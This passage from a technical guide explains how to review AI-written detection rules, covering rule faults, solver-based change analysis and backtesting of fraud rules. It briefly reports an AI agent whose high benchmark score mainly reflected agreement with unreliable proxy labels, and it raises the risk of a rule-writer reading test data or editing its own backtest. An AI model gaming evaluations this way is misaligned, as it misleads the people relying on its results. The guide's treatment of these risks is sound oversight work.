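Di Filippo and colleagues studied how well specialists do this kind of reading. They had an AI model write rules for Snort, an open-source intrusion detector with rules much like Suricata's, and gave a selection to ten researchers, engineers and academics whose experience ranged from one year to more than ten. For each rule, participants saw a description of the network, its known vulnerabilities and any published code for exploiting them. They then decided whether to adopt the rule and rated their confidence.

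The participants judged only 37.5% of the rules acceptable. The four most experienced rejected 11 of the 16 they judged (69%). If everyone judged four rules, as the figures imply, the other six rejected 14 of 24 (58%). The researchers concluded that expertise makes reviewers stricter, but the evidence is thin because the difference is about two verdicts.

The faults they found are more informative. Snort would load and run each of the following three rules. One had a message about repeated attempts to guess passwords for SSH, a remote login protocol, but its condition matched SMB, a file-sharing protocol. Another watched port 22 for a program that was using port 2222, so it would have missed the attack. One participant thought the third was so general that ordinary file transfers could trigger it.

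Participants seemed to check rules less thoroughly as the networks grew. In the simplest setting, they rejected 70% of the rules, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. In the last, more complex setting, they accepted 60%, with an average confidence of 3.3. Their comments in that setting tended to address one part of a rule, such as whether a piece of text was valid, rather than whether the whole rule suited the network. But the rules differed between settings, so some of the change may reflect better rules.

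The study has other limits. The rules came from DeepSeek-R1 70B, an older open-weight model, and current models may well make fewer mistakes. The researchers also removed rules with obvious hallucinations before participants saw them. In their wider sample, about 3% of rules contained an address or a vulnerability not based on the input, and the share rose to about 13% when the input included exploit code. A program can find such errors by comparing a rule with an inventory of the network, and it should do so before a person reviews the draft.

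The study's most important limit is that it had no independent record of which rules were faulty, so it shows which faults the ten participants noticed but not how many they all missed.

### Conditions that are missing

Syntax checkers offer little protection against these problems. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) trained small models to write Sigma rules and compared them with general-purpose models on 188 tasks. A program scored each rule's syntax, and an AI judge scored its logic. The general-purpose model Phi-4 and a version of it trained on Sigma rules had similar syntax scores, 7.89 and 8.17 out of 10, but their scores for detection logic were much further apart, at 6.20 and 8.01.

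One task was to detect someone using the download program curl to read files on the same computer. A correct rule must check both that the program is curl and that the command contains "file:///", the prefix for a local file. The model gpt-oss:20b wrote a rule that checked only for the prefix, so the rule would flag any program with that prefix in its command, including a browser opening a saved page. The rule scored 10 for syntax and 10 for its use of log fields, but 4 for selectivity, or how well it avoids unrelated events.

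The logic scores deserve some caution because the judge, gpt-oss:20b, was also one of the models under test, and no human specialist checked its verdicts. But the missing curl condition is a plain fault regardless of the judge's verdict.

A reader can miss this kind of fault because every line of the rule is correct. The judge had a reference rule to compare it with, but a reviewer of a new rule usually has none. The statement of purpose can partly replace it. If the statement describes the harm as "curl reading local files", the reviewer can try to match each word to a part of the condition and will find nothing for "curl".

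### What to look for in a network rule

In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) offer a more detailed guide for network rules. They worked with a commercial SOC and analysed about 30 million alerts from two of its customers over 390 days, during which the SOC reported 42 incidents. They examined 54 rules that produced many needless alerts, discussed possible improvements with two specialists, and arrived at six design principles.

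| Principle | Weaker rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Match the attack itself, not an indirect sign of it | Looks for the name of a scanning program | Looks for the test text that the program sends when probing for a particular flaw |
| Alert on attacks that succeed | Flags every request for an administrator page | Flags the request only if the server grants access |
| Limit repeated alerts | Raises an alert for every request from a scanner | Raises at most one alert per source each minute |
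| Make exceptions for known harmless events | Flags every program that uses a common web component | Leaves out a harmless program that the SOC has identified |
| Match what stays the same between versions of an attack | Covers one vulnerable page | Covers related vulnerable pages too |
| Allow the telltale text to move | Looks for "/login.cgi?cli=" | Looks for "/login.cgi?" and "cli=" separately |

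The first four principles should reduce needless alerts, and the last two should help a rule catch variations of an attack. Teuwen and Zambon tested these effects on 182 rules. In a group of 81 rules against attacks on public-facing software, those that matched the attack directly raised 78% fewer needless alerts. Among nine rules for a widely exploited flaw in the logging software Log4j, alerting only on successful attacks was associated with 36% fewer needless alerts, and limiting repeated alerts with 99% fewer. Rules that covered more versions of an attack raised more needless alerts in three of the six groups. Exceptions had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because few rules had any.

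An analyst at the SOC then rewrote some of the noisiest rules. Over 27 days, the new versions raised 98% fewer alerts than the originals. On a standard set of recorded attacks, they still detected every type of successful attack. They no longer raised alerts for a failed attempt to guess passwords or for scans that found nothing.

Teuwen and Zambon describe this as the same coverage with less work. That is fair for this SOC, which reports an incident only when at least one step of an attack succeeds. An organisation that wanted early warning of failed attempts would have lost coverage it needed. The principles therefore can't replace a statement of purpose, because a reviewer needs to know which attacks matter before deciding whether a rule that raises fewer alerts is better.

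The study's main measure, needless alerts per day, excludes missed attacks by design. The researchers reasoned that no single rule should have to catch everything and that coverage depends on the whole set. Their data came from only one SOC. A reviewer can use the table as a list of questions but shouldn't turn it into a score, for the same reason that a count of false alarms makes a poor score.

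Exceptions need particular care because, as Teuwen and Zambon warn, an attacker who knows about one may be able to meet its terms. The reviewer should ask who controls each condition. In the payments case, the thief chooses the amount. The account's age is harder to fake, but a thief can get around that condition by taking over an old account.

### Whether AI-written explanations help

AI rule-writers such as ADÉ often explain the rules they draft. Di Filippo and colleagues asked their ten participants whether such explanations helped them understand the Snort rules. The average ratings for the three networks were 3.0 to 3.1 out of 5. Depending on the network, 40% to 50% of participants gave a 4 or 5, and 30% to 40% gave a 1 or 2.

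These results are lukewarm, even though the researchers had removed bad explanations beforehand. They also measure only how helpful the explanations seemed. The study did not test whether an explanation helped anyone find a fault or led anyone to accept a bad rule, though an explanation could do either.

The text around a rule can help reviewers find faults. A participant caught the rule that confused SSH with SMB by reading both its message and its condition and noticing that they disagreed. Someone who read the message and trusted the condition would have approved a rule for SSH attacks that did not look at SSH traffic, which is a good reason to read the condition first.

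An explanation can also be true and still mislead. The payments firm's rule-writer might justify its exception by saying that small purchases by long-standing customers are rarely fraudulent. That may be true of small purchases in general, but the exception changes the outcome only for payments that another rule has already flagged. Of the 3,000 payments it would release, 60 (2%) are fraudulent, which is ten times the 0.2% rate for all the firm's payments.

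Reviewers get more from an explanation if they ask for claims they can check. The rule-writer could supply an event the rule should match, a similar event it should not match, and the source of each piece of text in the condition. One participant in the Snort study could not tell where the text in a rule came from, and a comment with a reference would have answered that. Phrases such as "low risk" or "highly targeted" help only if the rule-writer gives a number and the data behind it. Since the same system wrote the rule and the explanation, any misunderstanding of the task is likely to appear in both.

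### Questions that need data

Some faults don't appear in the rule's text. One rule that Teuwen and Zambon examined flags traffic from a standard component of the programming language Go, because some malware uses it. The description and the condition agree, and the reasoning is sound. But at the SOC, harmless programs that used the same component set off many alerts. Teuwen and Zambon note that it is notoriously difficult to estimate how rare a harmless behaviour is, and a reviewer who has only the rule can do little better than guess.

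The payments exception raises similar questions. The "account age" field might count from the day a customer joined or from the day the firm moved the account to a new system. The payment software might apply the exception before or after the stolen-card rule. The $300 estimate matters only if the 60 missed frauds are tests. To find out, the reviewer has to look at those payments and at what happened next on the same cards.

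## Working out exactly which events a rule would treat differently

The payments firm's exception for small purchases could let stolen cards through, depending on how it combines with the firm's other rules. A reviewer can settle this without payment records by working out which payments the old and new rules would treat differently.

Call the complete set of rules in force O, and the complete set with the proposed edit N. For any event x, O(x) and N(x) are the decisions that the two sets produce. The change set is every event for which those decisions differ:

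Change set = {x : O(x) ≠ N(x)}

When the only decisions are "flag" and "let through", the change set consists of newly flagged events, which only N flags, and newly released events, which only O flags. A reviewer should look at the two lists separately because new flags can inconvenience honest customers, while new releases can let fraud through.

The change set includes every possible event that the rule would treat differently. The 3,000 payments that the exception released in the backtest are only the members of that set from one month.

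Reading the edit doesn't reliably show which events will be treated differently, because O and N depend on every rule in the set and an edit usually shows only one. The same line can have different effects in different positions, and a long rewrite can have no effect. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a company that finds sensitive information on its public web page. An administrator quickly changes the access rules and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the edit changed.

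### An exception that switches off a blocklist

Suppose, to keep the example small, that the payments firm has only these rules:

```
1. If the card is on the stolen-card list, flag.
2. If the amount is under $50, flag.
3. Otherwise, let through.
```

The software reads from the top, and the first rule that matches decides. Rule 2 is a crude way to catch thieves who test cards with small purchases, and it causes most of the false alarms. The rule-writer puts its exception at the top:

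```
0. If the amount is under $50 and the account is over a year old, let through.
```

The rules use three yes-or-no attributes, so there are eight kinds of payment.

| Under $50 | Account over a year old | Card on stolen list | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Flag | **Let through** |
| Yes | Yes | No | Flag | **Let through** |
| Yes | No | Yes | Flag | Flag |
| Yes | No | No | Flag | Flag |
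| No | Yes | Yes | Flag | Flag |
| No | Yes | No | Let through | Let through |
| No | No | Yes | Flag | Flag |
| No | No | No | Let through | Let through |

The exception changes two rows, both for small payments from old accounts. The firm wanted to release these payments when the card is not on the stolen-card list. But the exception also releases them when the card is on the list, which the firm did not want, because the software applies the exception before it reaches the stolen-card rule. One event is enough to show the fault, such as a $45 payment from a three-year-old account with a card that its owner reported stolen this morning.

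An earlier rule masks a later one when it decides events that the later rule would have decided differently. Masking is hard to see in the text. In this example, the stolen-card rule is unchanged, and a comparison of the two files shows only one added line. If the rule-writer puts that line between rules 1 and 2 instead, only the intended row changes. Stripe's Radar always checks "allow" rules first, so there the exception would need the condition "and the card is not on the stolen-card list".

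An edit can also have no effect because another rule masks it. *The Margrave Tool for Firewall Analysis* (Nelson, Barratt et al.) gives an example in which a rule is added to a small firewall to stop a certain address from reaching the web server. An earlier rule already blocks everything from that address, so the change set is empty. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed et al., 2005) concludes that anyone who inserts or changes a firewall rule needs to analyse its position among the other rules thoroughly.

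### The record with firewalls

A firewall decides which traffic may enter or leave a network, usually by ordered rules like the ones above. People have maintained such rules by hand for decades, but they have not done it very well. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) checked 84 corporate rule sets from 2003 to 2005 for 36 kinds of error. In 42% of them, outsiders could reach Microsoft services that internet worms were exploiting. More than 60% had a rule that allowed some machines to send any kind of traffic to any destination.

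More complex rule sets had more kinds of error. Wool fitted this line to the data:

Kinds of error ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

For one of the two brands in the study, complexity is the number of rules times the number of network connections on the firewall, plus the number of machines and groups the rules can refer to. A rule set with a complexity of 100 would have about 6 kinds of error, and one with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14. Newer versions of the firewall software made no significant difference.

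The sample may overstate the problem, because the rule sets came from organisations that were buying software to audit them. But Wool did not know what each organisation wanted its firewall to do and counted only breaches of general good practice, so the count might not have included an exception that masked a company's own blocklist.

Nelson and colleagues looked directly for masking in an organisation's working firewall, which had 1,108 rules. Most of the rules never decided anything, and for 270 of these, this was at least partly because an earlier rule made the opposite decision. Somebody had presumably written each of the 270 to block or allow something, and the administrators found the results shocking.

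### How a program finds the differences

A table works for three attributes, but each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of rows. Fisler and colleagues analysed a policy from a real software system with 50 of them, which gives up to about a quadrillion combinations. Programs therefore turn the comparison into a problem in logic:

1. Translate both rule sets into formulas. Let S mean that the payment is under $50, A that the account is over a year old, and T that the card is on the stolen-card list. The old rules flag a payment if "T or S" is true. The new rules flag it if "(T or S) and not (S and A)" is true.
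2. Combine these into a formula that is true only when the rule sets disagree: "(old flags and new does not) or (new flags and old does not)".
3. Run a solver on the combined formula. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, or proves that there are none.
4. Turn the values back into an example event.

In the payments example, the solver might first return S and A true and T false, which is an ordinary small purchase by a long-standing customer. The firm wants to release those, so the reviewer adds "and T" to the formula and runs the solver again. The only remaining answer has all three true, which is the $45 payment with the stolen card. If the exception comes after the stolen-card rule instead, the same query has no answer. This proves that the edit releases no payment with a card on the list, which test payments could not prove, however many the reviewer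 ran.

Many current tools use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which can handle numbers, text and network addresses as well as yes-or-no values.

Fisler and colleagues built an early tool of this kind, Margrave, which used decision diagrams instead of an SMT solver. They showed that a comparison can expose a bad edit even if nobody has written formal requirements. In one test, they added teaching assistants to a university's rules about grades and carelessly gave them the same rights as professors. Margrave listed eight changes that newly granted access. Four involved official course grades, which the new role should not have affected. The example is small, and someone still had to notice that those four were wrong.

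Nelson and colleagues later extended Margrave to firewalls. On the firewall with 1,108 rules, Margrave took about three seconds to compare two versions that differed in one rule's decision, and 24 seconds to also identify the responsible rules. The tool's manual, Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, similarly compares two versions of a conference's rules on who may read submitted papers. The query returns an example of a person who is both an author and a reviewer, and who has been assigned a paper on which they have a conflict of interest. An administrator can judge this case without knowing logic.

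In *Firewall policy change-impact analysis*, Liu presents algorithms that compute the exact effect of a proposed firewall change before an administrator commits it. Liu notes that the algorithms also apply to other rule-based systems.

### Amazon's tools

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs such analyses on a much larger scale. Its customers write policies that decide who can read or change their data. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, which compares two policies. It determines whether one allows more than the other, less, or the same, or whether each allows something the other doesn't.

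In one Zelkova example, a narrow policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. A broad policy lets anyone read anything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova proves that the broad policy allows everything the narrow one does. The broad policy also allows more, since any outsider could read a class roster in the same folder.

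In 2018, Zelkova handled many millions of queries a day and answered 99% of a sample of one million within 160 milliseconds. At the time, it returned only a verdict, without an example event.

But analysing policies one at a time can give wrong answers. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a user role named Ace that tries to read photos belonging to a different account. The policy on the photos grants access to Ace's account but doesn't mention Ace, so on its own it seems to refuse the request. AWS nevertheless allows the request if Ace's own policy also allows it, because the account can pass its access on.

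Barnett and colleagues built a tool that analyses such policies together. It answers about two million requests a week inside Amazon, half of them within 182 milliseconds and 99% within 349. Before changing the access limits for a whole organisation, one internal team uses the tool to check that the new limits don't permit anything that should stay forbidden or remove access that applications need. A reviewer of a changed detection rule likewise needs to check both the events it newly lets through and the events it newly flags.

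AWS also has a rule language, Cedar, designed for this kind of analysis. In June 2025, AWS released open-source tools for comparing sets of Cedar rules. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* demonstrates them on a photo-sharing app with one long rule that lets people view their own photos and lets anyone view public image files. A developer splits it into three shorter rules: owners can view their photos, anyone can view image files, and nobody can view private files. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, although it is easier to read and seems to mean the same, because owners can no longer see their own private photos.

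According to *Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language's design, the translation of Cedar into logic is sound, complete and decidable. This means the analysis misses no differences and reports only real ones, and a solver can in principle always reach an answer.

### Combining a solver with an AI rule-writer

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses these tools to check policies that an AI writes. The system first breaks written requirements into small conditions, and a person or another AI approves each one. It then calculates from the approved conditions which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. The AI writes the policy but cannot change those targets. If the solver finds a request that the policy handles wrongly, the system sends that request back to the AI with an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy.

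The researchers tested this on 200 cases with independent reference policies. The model GPT-6-Luna alone wrote a policy equivalent to the reference in 132 cases (66%). With AutoCedar, it did so in 178 (89%).

AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 cases, though, and it returns a policy only after the solver confirms that the policy meets the approved targets. So 19 policies passed every check but did not match the reference. The proofs were valid, so the targets must have been wrong or too loose.

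Vatsa and colleagues explain how this can happen with an app for sharing an album. The requirements let band members download the tracks. If the AI represents "band member" as a general role, a member of any band can download them. Every later check uses the same definition, so only someone reviewing the definition can catch the mistake.

### What the comparison leaves out

A comparison of old and new rules also can't reveal a fault that both share. If the firm's rules have never covered a certain kind of fraud, that fraud won't appear in the change set.

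A solver can prove that the exception could release a stolen card, but the firm needs records to find out how often that would happen. Even counting the possible events can be difficult. For example, Zelkova treats a policy as public if it admits more than a certain number of network addresses, and *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) reports that this check is hard to write in a form that all of Zelkova's solvers support.

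The translation into logic must also match the running system. Nelson and colleagues describe a small business whose outer firewall had a rule to let the manager's computer reach the web. The rule never matched, because an inner firewall had already replaced the computer's address. Barnett and colleagues guarded against such mismatches by comparing their model with AWS's software on about 1,500 test cases. The two agreed on all of them, but the tests turned up two edge cases missing from AWS's public documentation.

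Detection rules often depend on things outside their text, which limits the analysis further:

- **Machine-learned scores.** A solver can treat a risk score as an unknown number. If the old and new rules agree for every possible score, they agree whatever the scoring model does. But if they disagree at a score of 12, the solver can't identify the payments that would get a 12. Retraining the model can also change decisions without changing any rule.
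- **Outside lists.** The payments example treats "on the stolen-card list" as yes or no, so its results hold for any list. They give no warning if someone deletes half the list.
- **Running counts.** A rule against more than five payments an hour depends on earlier payments, so the analysis has to include their history. If the software leaves blocked payments out of the count, an edit to one rule can change when another applies. For rate limits, AutoCedar's check on the approved condition confirms only that it names the counter and the threshold.

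If people can write rules in a general programming language such as Python, no method can compare the old and new rules in every case. Suppose the old rules let every payment through, and the new rules run some program P and flag the payment once P finishes. The two versions differ only if P finishes. A method that could always compare rule sets could therefore always determine whether a program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Many programs are still easy to compare. A time limit on each rule removes the theoretical obstacle, but the search for differences may still be far too large to complete.

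Solvers can fail on simpler languages too. Backes and colleagues found that two general-purpose solvers could not determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where each asterisk stands for any run of characters. A person can see that none does, because the first asterisk in `a*b*b*b` can stand for the extra "b" and whatever follows it. Amazon wrote its own solver to handle such patterns. Zelkova returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or encounters something it doesn't support.

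### What a reviewer can ask for

A restricted rule language is the most useful thing to ask for. It should have no loops, a fixed order of evaluation, and conditions that compare named fields with stated values. Other software can calculate scores, lists and counts and supply them as named fields. As long as that software stays the same, the old and new rules receive the same score for the same payment, and a solver can compare the rules without knowing how the scoring model works. Engineers can still write code for the fraud patterns that won't fit this language, but the reviewer should know which rules the comparison doesn't cover.

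Each proposal should come with a report that groups the events it would start or stop flagging and gives an example from each group. A program that the rule-writer cannot alter should produce the report, for the same reason that it shouldn't be able to edit its own backtest.

The firm can also turn parts of its statement of purpose into permanent queries. For example, "Any use of a card reported stolen" becomes a search for a payment that the new rules let through even though its card is on the stolen-card list. Because the query checks only the new rules, it also finds faults carried over from the old ones. If the query returns "unknown", the reviewer should hold the proposal until someone can explain why.

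A firm without these tools can do a small version of this analysis by hand. The reviewer asks for the complete list of rules in the order the software applies them, picks out those the exception could override, and fills in a table for the attributes those rules use. If the table gets too long to check, the reviewer can ask for a narrower exception that leaves the most important rules in force.

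## Testing a rule on past data, and what the past cannot show

To find out how many payments the firm's exception would release and how those payments turned out, the reviewer needs a backtest.

A backtest can quickly expose a plausible but wrong idea. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro judge whether programs were malicious from records of what they did when run. Gemini called one harmless program malicious, partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The researchers then had Gemini turn this suspicion into a rule and ran it on 7,006 harmless programs. It flagged 158 (2.3%), too many for practical use.

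### Setting up the test

The rule-writer attached a backtest to its proposal, but the reviewer should have someone run another one independently, in four steps:

1. Fix the period and the measures. Before anyone runs the rule, the reviewer writes down which months to use, which events count as harmful, and what result would be acceptable. For the exception, the main measure should be money saved and lost, using the costs in the statement of purpose.
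2. Keep part of the history from the rule-writer. If the review takes place in December 2026, the rule-writer might work from payments up to the end of April, and the reviewer would test on May, June and July. The split should be by date. If the firm held back a random tenth of all payments instead, the same stolen card could appear in both parts, and a rule that only recognised that card would seem to catch new fraud.
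3. Run both complete rule sets on the same events, with the data that the software had at the time. A card that its owner reported stolen on Tuesday was not on the stolen-card list on Monday, so a test that uses today's list will overstate what the rules catch.
4. Inspect the change set by hand, including later payments on the same cards.

Three months also give steadier figures than one. If the exception releases 60 frauds in one month, the long-run monthly average could be anywhere from about 46 to 77 because of chance alone. We estimate that the exception breaks even when each missed fraud leads to $160 in later losses, but the true break-even point could be anywhere from about $115 to $220. With 180 frauds over three months, that range narrows to about $130 to $190. These ranges assume that frauds happen independently, but thieves often use a card several times in a row, so the real ranges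 are wider.

Past data can be hard to withhold from a language model, because the model may have seen public data in training. Saul and colleagues used malware from 2019 and 2020, years before Gemini's knowledge cutoff in January 2025. To check whether this affected the result, they repeated the experiment with malware that first appeared in 2026. The new rules caught 93.9% of it, compared with 94.2% in the main experiment, so memorised examples probably don't explain the result. The researchers could not collect new harmless programs, so this check doesn't cover false alarms. A payment firm's records are private, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training, but a rule-writer that can query the firm's database may be able to read the data from the test months.

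### Why most alarms are false

The share of harmless events that a rule set flags is its false-positive rate. Together with recall and the base rate, it determines precision:

Precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this formula to an imaginary small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, it needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it raises 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

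The payments firm has the same problem in a milder form. Its current rules flag 8,800 of 998,000 harmless payments, a false-positive rate of 0.88%. The base rate is 0.2% and recall is 60%, so:

Precision = (0.002 × 0.60) ÷ (0.002 × 0.60 + 0.998 × 0.0088) = 12%

Catching every fraud at the same false-positive rate would raise precision only to 18.5%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 21.4%, even if the rules caught no more fraud.

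A reviewer should therefore ask what share of the test events were harmful. If half the payments in a test were frauds, the firm's current rules would have a precision of 98.6%, with no change in recall or the false-positive rate. The reviewer can correct for this by putting the firm's real base rate into the formula, as long as the harmless payments in the test resemble ordinary ones.

Precision also depends on what counts as harmful, which is often unclear in network security. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyses 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a University of Illinois supercomputing centre. About 0.01% were linked to successful attacks. The paper also explains why the rules raised about 14 million of the later alerts.

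| Reason for the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Harmless activity that the rule was meant to match, such as a planned security test | 48.91% |
| Failed attack | 27.37% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |
| Successful attack | 0.01% |

The precision of these rules is 0.01% if only successful attacks count as harmful. It is at least 27% if failed attacks count too, and would be 51% if every unknown alert were also an attack. Someone who chose the definition of "harmful" after seeing the results could make the same rules look useless or respectable, so the reviewer should choose it beforehand.

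Sorting the alerts took a lot of manual work. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, turned out to be a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up without documenting it. The centre's network is unusually open because outside researchers need access, and Yang and colleagues do not expect the percentages to hold elsewhere.

### Events that nobody checked

A backtest can count only the harmful events that someone found. In most fraud records, a payment without a fraud label is one that nobody has reported, and it may still be fraudulent. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats such cases as unlabelled because an auditor may never have checked them or may have missed the fraud. Network security has the same problem. At the supercomputing centre, four of the eleven successful attacks between 2018 and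 2022 set off no relevant network alert, and staff learned of them from account owners or other outside sources. For the same reason, Bertiger and colleagues could not calculate true recall for ADÉ's email rules.

The effect on a backtest depends on which way the proposed rule changes decisions. The exception releases payments that the old rules flagged, so the firm's staff will have checked many of them, and the labels are fairly good. The labels are incomplete because the staff can't keep up with their queue. The reviewer should ask how many of the 2,940 "harmless" payments anyone examined.

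Once the exception is in force, the staff stop checking these payments, so a fraud is recorded only if the cardholder reports it. Suppose cardholders report only half of the small frauds, and a year later somebody backtests a proposal to remove the exception. The records will show 30 frauds a month instead of the actual 60, and the fraud rate among the released payments will appear to be 1% instead of 2%. The exception will then look safer than it did when it was approved.

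The change set for a new blocking rule consists of payments that the old rules let through, which the staff never checked. If the rule catches a fraud that nobody reported, the backtest counts it as a false alarm.

If old decisions are treated as the truth to fill gaps in past data, a rule can score well just by agreeing with them. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on the work of a simulated company, includes a task in which the agent must identify couriers who steal orders. GPT-6 Astra counted a courier as a thief if the company's risk engine had deactivated that courier or staff had confirmed a theft. It built several statistical models and scored 0.932 on later data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the labels were reliable in only one direction, so the high score showed mainly that the models agreed with the old engine. Astra's instructions recommended using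 this history, and Astra called the labels proxies in its report.

*Patching the Blind Spots* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage such gaps can do at eBay. The company's filters remove suspicious transactions before they enter the training data, so a model trained on that history learns only from approved ones. But eBay also approves a small control group of transactions regardless of their risk scores, and their outcomes show what the filters would have hidden. When the researchers retrained a fraud model on the filtered history plus a month of newer data and tested it on the control group, its precision fell by about 42 percentage points at the same recall. Even a single small training step lowered precision by nearly 3 points. The researchers attribute these drops to the filtered data, though they tried only a few ways of retraining.

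A firm can get better labels by investigating some events at random. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can form a wrong picture of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for suspicious claims but some chance for every claim. For the payments firm, that would mean checking a few released payments at random every week, in addition to any live comparison group it keeps after approval.

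### Frauds that come to light late

Delayed labels do less harm than selective checking if the delay affects all events alike. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), the estimate then only lags. It becomes biased when the arrival of a label depends on the system's own decisions or on whether the event was harmful, and for fraud it usually depends on both.

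Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delay in a working detection system. They counted the time from the first fraud on a card to the moment when investigators blocked the card:

- within an hour, 1% of the cards;
- within a day, 30%;
- within a week to ten days, a large majority.

A backtest that included yesterday's payments would therefore treat as clean about 70% of the cards that thieves first used that day. Chargebacks, in which the bank returns a disputed payment to the cardholder, can arrive months after the transaction, as *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes about the payment company Ant International.

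Payment firms often wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model (Solozobov, 2026, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*). A review in December should therefore test a rule only on data through July, which means the test will miss the newest patterns of fraud.

The firm cannot fully cover the missing months by checking whether recent payments look like older ones. Solozobov tested this kind of check on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial changes added. It detected every change in how the transactions looked, but missed changes that affected only which ones were fraudulent.

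*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that no better analysis of the same records can solve this. Before any labels arrive for the payments a firm let through this week, its records would look the same whether none of those payments were fraudulent or all of them were. The records therefore can't guarantee that this week's risk is low. The firm has to assume something about how fast fraud can change, and the reviewer should ask the rule-writer's owners to state that assumption as a number.

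### What a clean sample proves

Random checks remove the bias, but they are a weak way to find rare events. Suppose the firm's staff investigate 3,000 random payments from the 990,000 that the current rules don't flag, and find no fraud. If the true fraud rate among unflagged payments is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

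(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.1%

At that rate, 990,000 payments would include about 990 frauds. In the payments case, the actual number is 800, so a sample with no frauds is compatible with more fraud than the firm has. With 800 frauds, the staff would get a sample with no frauds about 9% of the time.

Old samples are even weaker evidence. Deng's method gives the same bound for a clean sample, then adds an allowance for its age. If the firm assumes that the fraud rate among unflagged payments can rise by up to 0.01 percentage points a month, and the sample is four months old, the upper bound becomes 0.14%, or nearly 1,400 frauds.

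Random samples are even worse at measuring the effect of the exception, which raises missed frauds from 800 to 860 a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase with a standard statistical test, the firm would have to investigate about 3.9 million random payments before the change and as many after it, but it handles only a million payments a month.

Checking the 3,000 payments in the change set takes no more work than checking 3,000 random ones, and it answers the question directly. The check finds 60 frauds, a rate of 2%. If staff never checked these payments and checking all 3,000 at $4 each is too expensive, they could check a random 300 of them for $1,200. That sample would contain about six frauds on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1 in 500.

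The firm still needs some random checks of unflagged payments to find fraud that neither the old nor the new rules cover. But these checks take the same staff away from other work. In Deng's simulations on public financial data, a firm that audited sparsely took longer to gather enough evidence to automate a decision. Intensive auditing eventually created more work than it saved.

### Passing by luck

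A human author might test three or four versions of a rule. A rule-writer can test hundreds overnight and submit only the best. Suppose it tries 200 useless variants, each with a 1% chance of passing the backtest by luck. The chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The reviewer would see one rule with a good result and nothing about the other 199. The calculation assumes that the variants pass or fail independently. Close variants tend to pass or fail together, so the real chance is probably lower, but the reviewer can't estimate it without knowing how many variants there were.

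The same correction applies to random checks. If a firm uses 3,000 clean payments to support 200 separate claims and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them is wrong, the upper bound for each rises from 0.1% to about 0.28%.

Saul and colleagues' malware rules had no false positives in the month used to select them, because that was a condition of selection, but they produced some in later months. Gemini wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious programs. The researchers kept the 8,648 that ran properly, matched the program they came from and flagged none of the selection month's 7,006 harmless programs. In later months, when the researchers counted a match with any rule as a detection, the rules flagged 1.6% of harmless programs on average, and up to 3.5% in a single month. They still caught about 94% of the malware.

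Each rule's clean record was real, but a test on 7,006 programs can't reveal a very small error rate. If each harmless program flagged later had matched just one rule, an average false-positive rate of about 1 in 540,000 per rule would produce the 1.6%. Some of the increase may also come from changes in harmless software over the year. Saul and colleagues brought the average rate down to 0.24% by using Gemini to check programs that matched a rule, unless they matched more than six groups of similar rules.

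A strong result on the selection data also poorly predicts which rules will keep working. Qu and colleagues had three language models propose fraud rules that would adjust the scores of an existing fraud model. One rule checked for repeated failed payments to the same address by certain buyers. In the data used for screening, transactions that matched it were about 72 times as likely as average to be fraudulent. But on later data from eBay, the rules from the model that wrote it, a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, slightly worsened the existing detector, while those from the other two models improved it. On a public dataset of bank-account fraud, the ranking reversed and the same model's rules did best.

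Qu and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the rules from all three models. In a separate test, they set the rules and their weights using February 2026 data from eBay, then ran them unchanged on the next seven months. At the same recall, precision was higher than the existing detector's in every month, by 5.6 percentage points overall. In two months, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. This is a stronger test than a single backtest, but the rules never ran live, so fraudsters could not react to them.

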